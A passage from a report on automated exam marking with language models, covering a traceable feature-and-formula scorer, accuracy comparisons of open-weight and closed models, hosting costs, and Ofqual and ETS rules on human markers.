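1. **Extraction.** GPT-4.1 receives the exam question and 1,000 student responses, and lists 15 short statements that are common in them and help to tell them apart. One question asks how pandas and koalas resemble each other and differ from pythons, and "Pythons are generalists" is one of its statements. These are the analytic components. They may be false, because the aim is to record what students say.
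2. **Labelling.** For each response and component, a language model chooses 2 if the response directly paraphrases the statement, 1 if it paraphrases only the main parts, and 0 otherwise. The model writes some reasoning first, which the software discards. It runs repeatedly until one label has come up three times.
3. **Scoring.** A formula adds up a weight for every label and compares the total with a set of thresholds.

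Human marks enter only in the third phase. The method is called ordinal logistic regression, because it treats the scores as ordered steps. It calculates

$$\eta = \sum_{i} w_{i,\,f(r,c_i)}$$

where $f(r,c_i)$ is the label for component $c_i$ in response $r$, and $w$ is the weight for that component and label. The response gets score $j$ if $\theta_j \le \eta < \theta_{j+1}$. Training sets the weights $w$ and thresholds $\theta$ to fit responses that people have already marked.

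With 15 components and at least three runs for each, a single response takes at least 45 requests to the labelling model. An earlier design, Text Bottleneck Models, also needed repeated queries, in its case to GPT-4. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports that this limited its use to about 250 texts per dataset. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. They had OpenAI's closed o4-mini label 10,000 response-component pairs, then trained the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the outputs that agreed with the final labels. An exam provider can store and run the resulting detector itself.

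### What the split costs in accuracy

Kim and colleagues tested the system on ten questions answered by American schoolchildren. The table shows average agreement with the reference marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

| Scorer | All ten questions | Science | Informational reading | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained to score directly, with the rubric | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
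| AnalyticScore, labels from GPT-4.1-mini | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| AnalyticScore, labels from the distilled Llama | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 scoring directly from examples | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| AnalyticScore, labels from Llama before distillation | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

The second and fourth rows are the most useful comparison because both scorers use a Llama model of the same size. The model reaches 0.78 when it scores responses directly and 0.71 when it only detects statements for the formula, so making the score traceable lowered the result by about 0.07 on these questions. This counts against the strongest form of Rudin's claim, at least for text, although a better formula might narrow the gap. Even the opaque scorer was 0.10 below the human markers.

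AnalyticScore did better than GPT-4.1 scoring directly, which resembles what an institution gets when it sends a prompt to a rented model. Part of that advantage comes from the data, since AnalyticScore's formula was trained on more than 1,000 marked responses to each question, while GPT-4.1 was given ten examples of each score.

### A score that a candidate can check

Suppose an answer can earn 0, 1 or 2 marks, and the formula uses three features: a claim, evidence, and a link that explains how the evidence supports the claim. For simplicity, each feature is either present or absent. A claim adds 1.2 to the total, evidence adds 0.9 and a link adds 1.5. A total of at least 1.0 earns one mark, and at least 2.5 earns two.

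The detector finds a claim and evidence in a candidate's response, but no link. The candidate appeals and points to a sentence that she thinks makes the link. An examiner reads it and agrees.

| Feature | Weight | Original reading | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 1.2 | Present | Present |
| Evidence | 0.9 | Present | Present |
| Link | 1.5 | Absent | Present |
| **Total** | | **2.1** | **3.6** |
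| **Score** | | **1** | **2** |

The candidate knows what to contest because the link is the only feature she did not get credit for. The examiner only has to answer a narrow question about a particular sentence, and does not need to know how the detector works. If the examiner disagrees with her, the provider can say that the score is 1 because the response does not explain how the evidence supports the claim. That statement accurately describes how the score was calculated, which the provider could not claim about a rationale written by the model.

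The provider can also handle the appeal without the original model, because it needs only the script, the labels it stored and the formula. The candidate could therefore contest her score in May 2027 even if the detector was a closed model that its owner had since retired. The provider would still have to decide whether the examiner rechecks all three features or only the disputed one, because the detector may also have credited her with something she did not write.

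With a label for partial matches, the score can depend on whether the examiner considers the link partial or complete. If a partial link is worth 0.3, the total comes to 2.4 and the score stays at 1. The detectors also did worst on this distinction. Kim and colleagues had seven people label 50 pairs of responses and statements in each subject area, and compared the majority label with the models' labels. The distilled Llama agreed well with the majority overall, with a kappa of about 0.90 in science, 0.72 in informational reading and 0.81 in literature, but its F1 score for the partial label alone was between 0.17 and 0.26. (F1 combines the share of the model's partial labels that were right with the share of true partial labels it found, and 1 is perfect.) The published confidence intervals are at most 0.02 wide, which seems far too narrow for 50 pairs, so all of these figures are less certain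 than they look.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* likewise found that a model agreed well with experts on two-way judgements but less well as the rubric became finer. A provider might therefore do better by splitting a complicated feature into several yes-or-no ones.

### Errors in detection and errors in weighting

A wrong score can come from either half of the system. If the detector misses a link, the mistake affects one response, and an examiner can correct it by reading the response. If the formula gives links too little weight, the error affects every candidate who wrote one. An examiner could confirm all of a candidate's features and the score would still be wrong, so the provider would have to change the formula and rescore everyone.

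Errors in weighting are easier to find because an exam board can inspect the whole formula. In the example, a response with a claim and a link but no evidence totals 2.7 and earns both marks. A link should be impossible without evidence, but a detector that judges each feature separately could report this combination. The board could notice the problem by checking the eight possible combinations, without marking any scripts, and send any such response to an examiner. With 15 components and three labels each, there are over 14 million combinations, but the board can still read the 45 weights. It might find, for instance, that a false statement earns credit because strong students happen to make it often.

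A simple sum also cannot make evidence count only when there is a claim for it to support, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may miss such logic. If many models can be about equally accurate, as Rudin's supporters argue, the chosen weights are partly arbitrary. Suppose another formula fitted the human marks just as well but gave 1.4 for a claim and 1.2 for evidence. The candidate's original total would have been 2.6, and she would have received two marks without an appeal.

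Errors in detection are harder to see and may be common. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries in COMPAS surveys, which have more than 130 entries each, over half of the surveys will contain a mistake. Likewise, if a detector labels each of 15 statements correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, 54% of responses will have at least one wrong label. Most of these errors would not push the total across a threshold, but some would.

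The detector's errors may also affect some candidates more than others. Suppose it misses 5% of links in responses by native speakers and 15% in responses by non-native speakers, perhaps because it expects certain phrases. Among candidates who supplied all three features, 5% of native speakers and 15% of non-native speakers would lose a mark. The formula treats everyone identically, so reading it would not reveal the problem. The provider would need matched pairs, as with any other language model, but they would be easier to interpret because whether a response contains a link is a narrower question than how good the response is, and a person can check the answer.

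The detector is still a language model, and nobody can say why it judged a feature present. Its judgements may also influence one another. *Inside the Scorer* found that the internal directions for most marking criteria had similar effects on the overall score. If a detector behaves similarly, it may be more likely to find a link in a well-written response. Nobody has tested AnalyticScore for this.

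Accurate final scores do not prove that the detector's labels are accurate. On the literature questions, GPT-4.1-mini's labels had a kappa of only about 0.53 with the human labels, compared with 0.81 for the distilled Llama's, yet the final scores were equally accurate. The weights are fitted to whatever labels the detector produces, so they can compensate for its systematic errors. This could cause problems in an appeal. If a detector finds only the clearest links, the label "link present" will mostly mark unusually strong responses, and training may give it a large weight. An examiner who applies the definition more generously would then award that weight for a modest sentence. A provider should therefore have people relabel a sample of responses and check that the formula still gives sensible scores with their labels.

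Correcting the labels or weights cannot fix an incomplete list of features. Kim and colleagues did not test whether their components covered the skills that the questions were meant to measure, because they had no access to the reasoning behind the questions' design. They suggest that test developers review the list. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a system that starts from the rubric. A language model converts the rubric into a checklist with rules about what counts as evidence, and the software stores the checklist with a digital fingerprint and uses it unchanged for every response. The checklist ties the features to the official criteria, and the fingerprint makes later changes detectable. The checklist can still be incomplete if the rubric omits something or the model misinterprets it.

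AnalyticScore is particularly weak here because it looks for statements that many students make. A candidate who gives a sound argument that nobody else thought of could get a 0 for all 15 components. An examiner would recognise the argument on appeal but would find no entry for it in the formula to correct.

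## Accuracy, cost and forms of access between an API and self-hosting

In Kim and colleagues' system, a small open-weight Llama did almost as well as a closed model, but the Llama had extra training and only had to detect statements. A provider that wants to use weights it can inspect for ordinary marking still needs to know how much accuracy it would lose and how much it would pay.

### Open-weight and closed models as markers

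*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) compared closed and open-weight models on 12,979 school essays and 2,466 texts from an exam for learners of English. An early version covered nine models and the published version covered eleven, with the same main conclusion. Most of the models marked the essays twice, once from the rubric alone and once with three marked examples. The table gives some results from the early version.

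| Model | Access | Correlation with human marks, no examples | Correlation, three examples | Kappa, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | 0.595 | 0.553 | 0.964 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 0.309 | 0.580 | 0.960 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Open-weight | 0.492 | 0.560 | 0.955 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open-weight | 0.504 | 0.548 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 0.436 | 0.349 | 0.943 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Weights, data and code | 0.357 | – | – |

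The kappas look superb, but they cannot describe the same scores as the correlations. Suppose the human marks have standard deviation $s_h$, the model's marks have standard deviation $s_m$, the two sets have correlation $r$, and their averages differ by $d$. The formula for quadratic weighted kappa then works out as

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,r\,s_h s_m}{s_h^2 + s_m^2 + d^2}$$

Because $2 s_h s_m$ is never larger than $s_h^2 + s_m^2$, kappa cannot exceed a positive correlation. One possible explanation is that the kappas pool questions with different scales. Some questions carry at most 3 marks and one carries 60, so a model that merely used the right scale for each would seem to agree closely with people.

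The correlations are therefore the safer figures to rely on. With three examples, GPT-4, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 were about equally good, but none was very good, since a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in human marks. Without examples, GPT-4 was clearly better than the other two.

Oketch and colleagues also compared the models' errors by age and race on the English exam and found similar patterns in the leading open-weight and closed models. The gaps reached about 5% for two types of text and were smaller elsewhere. The study split writers by age only at 25 and by race only into Asian and non-Asian, so it could not reveal a difference between, say, Korean and Japanese speakers.

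*Beyond Holistic Scores* compares GPT-5.1, a much newer model than GPT-4, with Ministral-3 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The models rated five traits of argumentative school essays as weak, fair or strong. For content, kappa was 0.46 for Ministral and 0.45 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 did better on word choice (0.42 against 0.29) and sentence fluency (0.34 against 0.19), but only the difference in fluency was statistically significant. With three runs of each model, the test could easily have missed other differences.

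The choice between open-weight models made a larger difference. In another set of runs, Ministral reached 0.49 for content and Gemma 3 12B only 0.09. BigBird, an older and smaller neural network, was trained on 1,069 marked essays on the same question. It beat every language model on all five traits, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.61. An exam provider with a thousand marked scripts may therefore do better by training its own small model than by renting a large one. Similarly, Gayed reports an earlier experiment in which open-weight models with extra training on 480 essays matched or exceeded closed ones.

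Most of these figures measure agreement with one set of marks, although human markers often disagree. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a model could replace one marker without lowering agreement within the group. They tried 15 open-weight models on 631 German responses by economics and medical students, which two to five people had marked on up to 23 criteria per task. For 91 of the 103 criteria across all eight tasks, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace a human marker.

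The count of 91 is a best case, because it comes from picking the best combination for each criterion after seeing the results and lets the model replace whichever rater fits the group worst. Only 14.6% of the tests succeeded. Models matched human agreement most easily where it was already poor. For example, the human raters agreed barely more often than chance on whether an answer about energy saving reached a clear conclusion. The study is evidence that open-weight models can be useful additional markers, but it cannot show whether they have caught up with closed models, because no closed model rated the students' work.

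### Where closed models keep a lead

Newer closed models did better than open-weight ones in one comparison, though not on every task. *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested three closed and four open-weight models on scoring 55 research proposals by computer science students and 110 of the students' reviews of each other's proposals. The models gave separate scores on 31 criteria for a proposal and 22 for a review.

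Because instructors often disagreed, the researchers compared the spread of scores. They grouped texts by their middle human score on a criterion, and within each group measured how far the model's distribution of scores, $Q$, was from the human one, $P$:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \ln\frac{Q_k}{M_k}, \qquad M_k = \frac{P_k + Q_k}{2}$$

This measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero if the distributions are the same. If half the human scores in a group are 1 and half are 2, and the model always gives 2, the divergence is about 0.22.

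The closed models tended to come closer to the human scores. Claude Opus 4.6 did well on both proposals and reviews. GPT 5.2 was the best model on proposals but among the worst on reviews, while Llama 3.3 70B did well on reviews but poorly on proposals. An institution that chose the best model for one task could therefore get one of the worst for the other.

The gap can affect a student's mark. One proposal described goals but never stated a research question, and two instructors gave it 0 and 1 out of 2 for that criterion. GPT 5.2 gave it 0 with a comment that the question was missing, while Llama 3.3 gave it 2 with a comment that the question was clearly formulated. It is a serious problem if a model credits students with things they did not write, even if anyone can inspect its weights.

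The same pattern appears in finance. In *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on tasks such as extracting the terms of a bond and writing a company profile. Four AI judges scored the results from 0 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and traceability to a source. Three closed models averaged between 4.09 and 4.31, and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 3.15. According to the main judge, Llama trailed the best closed model by 0.84 points on extracting bond terms and by 2.23 on finding relevant clauses in a collection of documents.

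This is thin evidence about open-weight models in general. Ahuja tested only one, which was already old, and two of the four judges were also among the models being compared. However, all four judges ranked Llama last. If the difference between tasks holds more widely, it favours the split design described in the previous section, because an open-weight model falls behind least when picking out facts from a text.

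The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months in general capability. An exam provider that validates a model and then freezes it for a session uses an older model anyway, so this lag may matter little. But many institutions cannot run the best open models, and one with two graphics processors is more than four months behind. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) covers only small and medium-sized models because the largest need expensive specialist equipment.

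### The price of a script

Suppose a closed model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The rubric and the essay take 3,000 tokens, and the model returns a score and a comment of 500. Each script then costs

$$3{,}000 \times \frac{4}{1{,}000{,}000} + 500 \times \frac{20}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.012 + 0.010 = 0.022 \text{ dollars}$$

If hosting an open-weight model for one exam session costs an illustrative $20,000, it becomes cheaper than the API above 20,000/0.022, or about 909,000 scripts. Real prices vary widely. In May 2026, Ahuja estimated that a call with 5,000 input and 2,000 output tokens would cost $0.04 to $0.06 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $0.20 to $0.30 with Claude Opus 4.7. The same call would cost $0.06 at the prices assumed here.

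In general, if hosting has a fixed cost $F$, each script costs $a$ through the API, and each script adds $s$ to the cost of running one's own machines, the two options cost the same at

$$n = \frac{F}{a - s}$$

If $s$ is as large as $a$, hosting never becomes cheaper. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest as in the example.

| Change | Scripts needed to break even |
|---|---|
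| None | 909,000 |
| The closed model also bills for 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning | 164,000 |
| The provider has each script marked five times and takes the majority | 182,000 |
| Running its own machines costs the provider an extra $0.01 per script | 1.7 million |
| The provider also needs $40,000 of staff time | 2.7 million |
| The alternative is a rented open-weight model at a tenth of the price | 9.1 million |

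The middle of the table is probably closer to reality than the top, because $20,000 buys only a limited amount of marking. On two A100 processors, the fastest model that Zyska and colleagues ran took 110 seconds per proposal, so 600 proposals would take about 18 hours. The slowest model would take about 72. For 909,000 scripts, even the fastest would need more than three years, or 39 pairs of processors to finish in a month. A single mark with a short comment would be much quicker than 31 scores with a reason for each, but more scripts would still need more machines. Extra runs and long reasoning also take up time on self-hosted machines, so they strengthen the case for self-hosting less than the table suggests.

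Small open models can also mark essays on much cheaper hardware. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) ran four of them on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. In nearly every set-up, the models became harsher relative to the human marks as essays got longer. When giving a single overall score, two of them marked short essays too generously and long ones too severely. Scoring each part of the rubric separately largely removed this trend for the better-calibrated models.

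Claims that open-weight models are far cheaper usually refer to paying for API access to them. Oketch and colleagues report that Llama 3 was up to 37 times more cost-efficient than GPT-4, but they used both models through paid APIs, at January 2025 prices. GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the comparison, and GPT-4o did about as well when given examples. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, found a smaller difference. Among models that got more than half the unaltered questions right, a correct answer cost $0.049 with closed models and $0.015 with open-weight ones.

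A university with 600 scripts would pay about $13 through the API at the example's prices. Buying processors won't save it money, so it needs another reason to host a model itself.

### Staff, data, security and liability

Confidentiality is often that reason. The grant-scoring study used models that worked offline because the funder required it, and Zyska and colleagues point out that students may not consent to having their work sent to a public API. Renting an open-weight model does not solve this, because the work still goes to another company's server. As a partial workaround, Baumartz and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 improve the wording of their prompts without showing it any student work, then ran the prompts on local models.

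A provider that hosts its own marking model has to keep the machines running, and demand in education comes in bursts. On the platform that Zyska and colleagues used, activity rose sharply just before deadlines, and unusually long inputs sometimes exhausted the processors' memory. The provider therefore needs spare capacity and staff who can deal with a failure in results week. It also needs staff who can train a probe or run a patching experiment, because without them access to the weights is of little use.

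Hosting also changes who can attack the system. The supplier guards the weights of a closed model, but an institution that downloads a model has to guard its own copy. An insider could alter that copy cheaply, as Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment with mortgage decisions illustrates. Recording a digital fingerprint of the files and checking it before each session would catch a changed copy. A harder problem is that a tutoring company could download the same model and search for phrases that raise scores, without sending the exam provider any queries. Extra training on private scripts would make such a search less reliable but would not rule it out.

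If a mark is wrong, the candidate will complain to the exam provider whichever model it used. If the provider rents the model, the contract may let it recover some of its costs from the supplier. Open-weight licences generally disclaim any warranty, so a provider that downloads a model usually bears the loss itself.

### Partial access

Several arrangements between a bare API and self-hosting give an institution some of the access that the API alone does not.

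| Arrangement | What it restores | What the customer still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Dated version of a closed model | The same model until the retirement date | Keep it afterwards, or confirm that nothing around it has changed |
| Dedicated or private hosting of a closed model | More control over where data go, and sometimes a longer life for a version | Read the weights or activations |
| Fine-tuning through the provider | Marking closer to the institution's own standard | See what the training changed, or take the result elsewhere |
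| Token probabilities | How close a script came to the next mark | Learn what in the script produced the probabilities |
| Rented open-weight model | A choice of hosts, and a public copy to check them against | Control the host's settings |
| Remote access to activations | Experiments on the internals without buying processors | Use it on a model whose owner does not offer it |
| Confidential access for an auditor | An outsider's examination of the internals | Repeat the examination |
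| Published documentation | Facts about training, testing and intended use | Verify most of them |

Dedicated hosting is the most direct solution to model retirement. The customer usually pays for reserved machines whether or not they are busy, so the calculation is similar to the break-even one above. An exam provider that marks for six weeks a year would pay for a lot of idle time. After the marking season, it could reduce the cost by reserving only enough capacity to rerun disputed scripts.

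Remote access to activations already exists for open-weight models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research project based at Northeastern University, runs large models on shared computers. A researcher writes a short program that reads or changes activations at chosen layers, sends it to NDIF, and gets the results back. An exam provider could try a patching experiment this way before buying processors, but it should use invented essays because the text leaves the provider's own systems.

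A closed provider could offer something similar. The customer would send a marking prompt, an essay and a permitted experiment, and receive the effect on the score but not the weights. This would be a limited form of what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. Detailed activations could help a competitor copy the model, but the provider could limit this risk by returning only summaries, such as the change in the expected score when the customer removes one direction.

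Auditors can get more access under a confidentiality agreement. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Those pledges came out of a debate about the pace and dangers of frontier development, so an evaluator would have no particular reason to test how a model marks school essays. An exam provider could benefit indirectly, for example if an evaluator confirmed that the company serves the model version it names. To get evidence about its own marking, the provider would need an auditor with internal access, the exact marking prompt, and permission to report what was tested, what failed, and which version the results apply to.

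Documentation requires the least cooperation from a supplier. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. A buyer can use the index to find what a supplier has not disclosed and require answers in the contract. But the index rates a company's disclosure, and a high score would not explain any candidate's mark. Published weights do not guarantee good documentation either, as Islam and Zaman's low counts for open-weight releases showed.

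### Interpretability inside the companies

A company that owns a closed model can run every experiment on it that an outsider can run on an open-weight model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the computation estimated the answer's rough size and another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Customers could see only that description. Gurnee and colleagues published further work on a closed model's internals in July 2026.

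Such research could help an exam provider if the company applied it to marking. Customers mostly get general findings on tasks the company chose, often about an earlier version of the model than the one they rent. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A finding about addition does not apply to essays, and the studies of bias in the earlier sections suggest that even a change in a prompt's layout can undermine a finding about a model's internals.

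A customer can check some consequences of a model provider's claim from the model's outputs. If the company reports that its model scores grammar separately from vocabulary, an exam provider can add grammatical errors to a few hundred scripts and see whether the vocabulary marks stay the same. This test cannot confirm that the model works internally as the company describes.

It could, however, test whether the company's methods can detect a known bias. An independent auditor could fine-tune several copies of the model through the provider's service, training some of them to be biased against, say, informal phrasing. The company's interpretability team would then have to identify the biased copies without seeing the training examples. If the team succeeded, its report on the real marker would deserve more trust. The audit would cost far more than $0.022 a script, but exam boards that rent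 the same model could share the expense.

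## How exam bodies and universities have responded

More access to a model can give an exam body more evidence about how the model marks, but someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Ofqual decides this for GCSEs, A levels and other regulated qualifications in England. It does not accept AI as the sole marker, whether an exam board uses a closed API or runs its own copy of a model. ETS, the American organisation that runs the GRE and TOEFL tests, has used automated scoring for years, and its researchers have worked out what evidence a generative model's scores would need. Universities mark their own students' work. In England and Wales the law protects their marks, but this protection may not cover a mark that no person has judged.

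### England's requirement for a human marker

Ofqual oversees about 240 awarding organisations, which set and mark qualifications and issue about 11 million certificates a year. In its policy paper on AI, Ofqual (2024) said it had written to all of them in September 2023 to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work breaks its rules, which require human judgement in marking decisions. Ofqual was also taking a precautionary approach, because bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how marks are decided could make results unfair.

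The requirement for human judgement is based on a definition. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from one awarding organisation, quotes Ofqual's description of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Software is not a person, so it cannot meet this definition, however accurate it is. This applies to closed models and equally to an open-weight model with a complete mechanistic explanation. However, better evidence could answer the precautionary concerns, and Ofqual could then change the definition.

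The rule still lets computers do some marking. Ofqual's policy distinguishes AI, which it describes as adaptive and autonomous, from systems that apply a scheme human experts have fully specified. If the correct answer to a science question is "oxygen", examiners can decide in advance which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol counts, and software can apply those decisions to every script. As Williamson explains, experts have already used their judgement in writing the question and the mark scheme. With an essay, markers do much of the judging as they read. A language model that detects features for a formula to add up, as in Kim and colleagues' system, would probably count as AI under this policy, because no expert has specified how it decides whether a feature is present.

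The word "sole" in the 2024 wording does not settle how much of the marking AI may do. Williamson writes at one point that AI would not comply as a "sole or primary" marker, which is stricter. If an exam board averaged an examiner's mark with a model's, the model would not be the sole marker, but it is unclear whether it would be a primary one. Williamson lists this arrangement among the known designs and treats how much human involvement is needed as an unresolved regulatory question.

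Even if Ofqual changed its definition of an assessor, a board using an opaque model would have trouble with two other Ofqual conditions. Condition H1.1 requires consistent marking regardless of who the assessor and the learner are, or where the learner takes the qualification. Condition H5.2 requires the marking to take account of all the admissible evidence in a response. A board can prove that it sent the whole essay to a model, but not that the mark depended on all of it. The deletion test suggested earlier would show only what the model usually does. If deleting the second half of a single script left its mark unchanged, the model might have ignored that half, or it might have earned no marks.

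### Four kinds of scoring system

Williamson's comparison of four kinds of automated marker, mentioned in the first section, also covers where each system's biases can come from.

| | Feature-based engine | Neural network trained only on marked scripts | Language model fine-tuned on marked scripts | Language model given only a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the builder specify all the training data? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
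| Does the builder control the training data? | Fully | Fully | Only the marked scripts | No |
| Can it learn bias from the human marks? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it pick up bias from other training data? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A fine-tuned language model can acquire bias from both human marks and its general training text. A prompted model avoids bias from the exam's own markers but can still have bias from its general training text. The "No" for bias from human marks may not hold in practice, because exam providers often put a few marked examples in the prompt, and those examples can reflect the markers' preferences.

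The comparison does not distinguish between closed and open-weight models. The difference is small for these four rows, because most open-weight models are released without their training data. OLMo's training data are public, but an exam board using the model would still not have chosen them.

Prompted models are attractive in England because exam boards write new papers for each session and rarely reuse or pre-test questions, so they have no marked answers to train a dedicated marker on before the exam. However, Schneider and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, recommend checking an automated marker of short answers on the questions in each new exam, because accuracy can differ considerably between questions. They acknowledge that this removes much of the saving, since people would first have to mark a sample of the new scripts.

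There is also a practical obstacle: most candidates in these exams write by hand, so software has to turn a scanned script into text before a language model can mark it. Williamson warns that recognition software based on language models may replace the words on the page with more common ones and correct apparent errors. A candidate could get credit for a word she misspelled, or lose a mark because the software replaced an unusual but accurate word. A board would need to keep the scan and check the transcription before investigating the marking model.

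### Appeals against a model's mark

Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, connects the ban on sole AI marking with a candidate's right to challenge a result. His evidence to MPs on 13 January is transcribed in the Education Committee's *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026). He thinks a candidate in a high-stakes exam should be able to ask why an examiner gave a particular mark, which is difficult when the mark came from an "impenetrable black box". He also regards it as a principle of natural justice that a candidate can ask a different person to look at the work.

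Bauckham then raises a harder problem. Suppose a person reviews a script and decides that the AI marked it wrongly. The same system marked the other candidates' scripts, so Bauckham asks whether their marks are wrong too, even if they have not requested a review.

Whether correcting only the appealed scripts is enough depends on what caused the error. Suppose a model marks 100,000 essays and gives 4,000 of them one mark too few because it penalises informal phrasing. If 5% of those candidates appeal and human examiners correct their marks, 200 candidates get the right result and 3,800 do not. If the model had instead made an isolated error on one script, correcting that script would be enough. The board cannot tell from a single successful appeal which kind of error the model made.

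The board could look for a pattern among the successful appeals and test it with matched pairs of scripts. If rewriting informal phrases in formal English raised the marks of a few hundred scripts, the board would have a likely cause and could look for the other affected scripts. It would need the original model to do this properly. If the provider had since retired that model, the board might have to re-mark far more scripts by hand.

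Williamson also points out that if examiners re-mark only the affected scripts, those candidates are in effect judged by slightly different criteria from everyone else. If nobody can explain the error, the board may have to consider re-marking every script. But when the affected candidates can be identified, re-marking only their scripts seems less unfair than knowingly leaving them with the wrong result.

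Human examiners also make mistakes, and Williamson says that a second marker is unlikely to check a script unless the board selects it for quality assurance or investigates it after the results. But an examiner's mistakes affect only the scripts that examiner marks, and a reviewer brings a separate judgement. Rerunning the same model neither limits its mistakes to one examiner's share of the scripts nor adds a separate judgement.

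Research by Newton, which Williamson describes, suggests that people tend to tolerate random error more readily than bias, because a qualification is supposed to replace favouritism as a way of distributing opportunities. A 2013 account of essay-scoring engines, also in Williamson's paper, describes the move from human to automated scoring as an exchange of random error for systematic error. A language model may add systematic error without removing random error, since it can be biased and still give the same essay different marks on different runs.

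Bauckham also told the committee that the grading arrangements in 2020, when the government cancelled exams during the pandemic, separated grades too far from students' own performance and did not hold public confidence. An AI marker would at least work from each student's script, but students would have to trust a process they could not follow. Williamson notes that they currently expect experts who understand their work to judge it.

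### Quality assurance of human marking

Ofqual encourages exam boards to use AI in ways that let a person decide the mark. When it published the working paper in January 2026, Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. Bauckham gave MPs the example of using AI to detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marks.

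In one arrangement, the model and an examiner mark every script independently. If their marks differ by more than a set amount, a second examiner marks the script. Suppose examiners make serious errors on 300 of 10,000 scripts, and the comparison flags 240 of these along with 485 (5%) of the 9,700 correctly marked scripts. The second examiner then marks 725 scripts and can correct 240 errors. A random selection of 725 scripts would include only about 22 with serious errors.

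A candidate benefits from this even if nobody can explain how the model works, because her mark still comes from a person who can give reasons for it. The model only helps decide whether another person reviews the mark. Its mistakes also do less harm. An unnecessary flag takes up some examiner time, and a missed error leaves the candidate where she would have been without the model.

Comparing the examiner's mark with the model's can miss a bias that they share. If both undervalue informal writing, their marks will agree and the comparison will not flag the script. A board that treated agreement as proof of accuracy would then be more confident in a biased mark than before. Williamson recommends checking whether some groups of candidates have more discrepancies than others, but this can also miss a shared bias. Matched pairs would be a better test of the model's contribution to that bias.

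A board can also use the discrepancies to decide which examiners need more training. In another arrangement, the model marks most responses and people mark the ones it is likely to get wrong. This saves more money, but Williamson considers it a risk to fairness because a person may mark one candidate's essay while the model marks a similar one. Ofqual's current rules also forbid it, because AI would be the sole marker of the scripts that people don't mark. In a third design, the model marks some assessment objectives and a person marks the others. The board then has to make sure the candidate doesn't get credit for the same point twice.

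Replacing examiners could also weaken the checks on AI. Many examiners are practising teachers, who learn about assessment through marking and take that knowledge back to their schools. If boards stopped employing most of them, fewer people could recognise a faulty mark or take over when a system failed during the exam season. Williamson adds that a model trained on one year's marks preserves that year's standards, although examiners' understanding of good work in a subject may change.

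On 16 July 2026 Ofqual updated the policy it first set out in Ofqual (2024). The new introduction gives more weight to efficiency, productivity and growth, and keeps the five objectives of fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation. *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, quotes Ofqual's statement that its regulatory approach "remains the same".

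In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association, which promotes technology in assessment, welcomes the update as a sign that the debate is moving on from whether AI has a place in assessment to how to adopt it responsibly. This position is compatible with the ban on sole AI marking, because a person can still award the mark when AI is used for the purposes the association lists, which include designing assessments, supporting examiners and strengthening quality assurance.

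### The evidence that ETS researchers ask for

Automated essay scoring is well established in TOEFL and the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate study. ETS's e-rater, one of the feature-based engines described earlier, is not generative.

ETS also asks for evidence about its human markers. According to Williamson's summary, ETS's 2022 best-practice guide recommends that markers show they can score accurately before they begin, and that managers watch for individual markers becoming harsher or more lenient. For automated systems, the guide recommends that developers link the system's features to the construct the exam measures, test the system on unusual responses, and compare its performance across groups of candidates.

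The guide also covers statistical measures of agreement. One of them, the proportional reduction in mean squared error, compares a machine's marks with the average mark an essay would get from a very large number of human markers:

$$\mathrm{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(T-M)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

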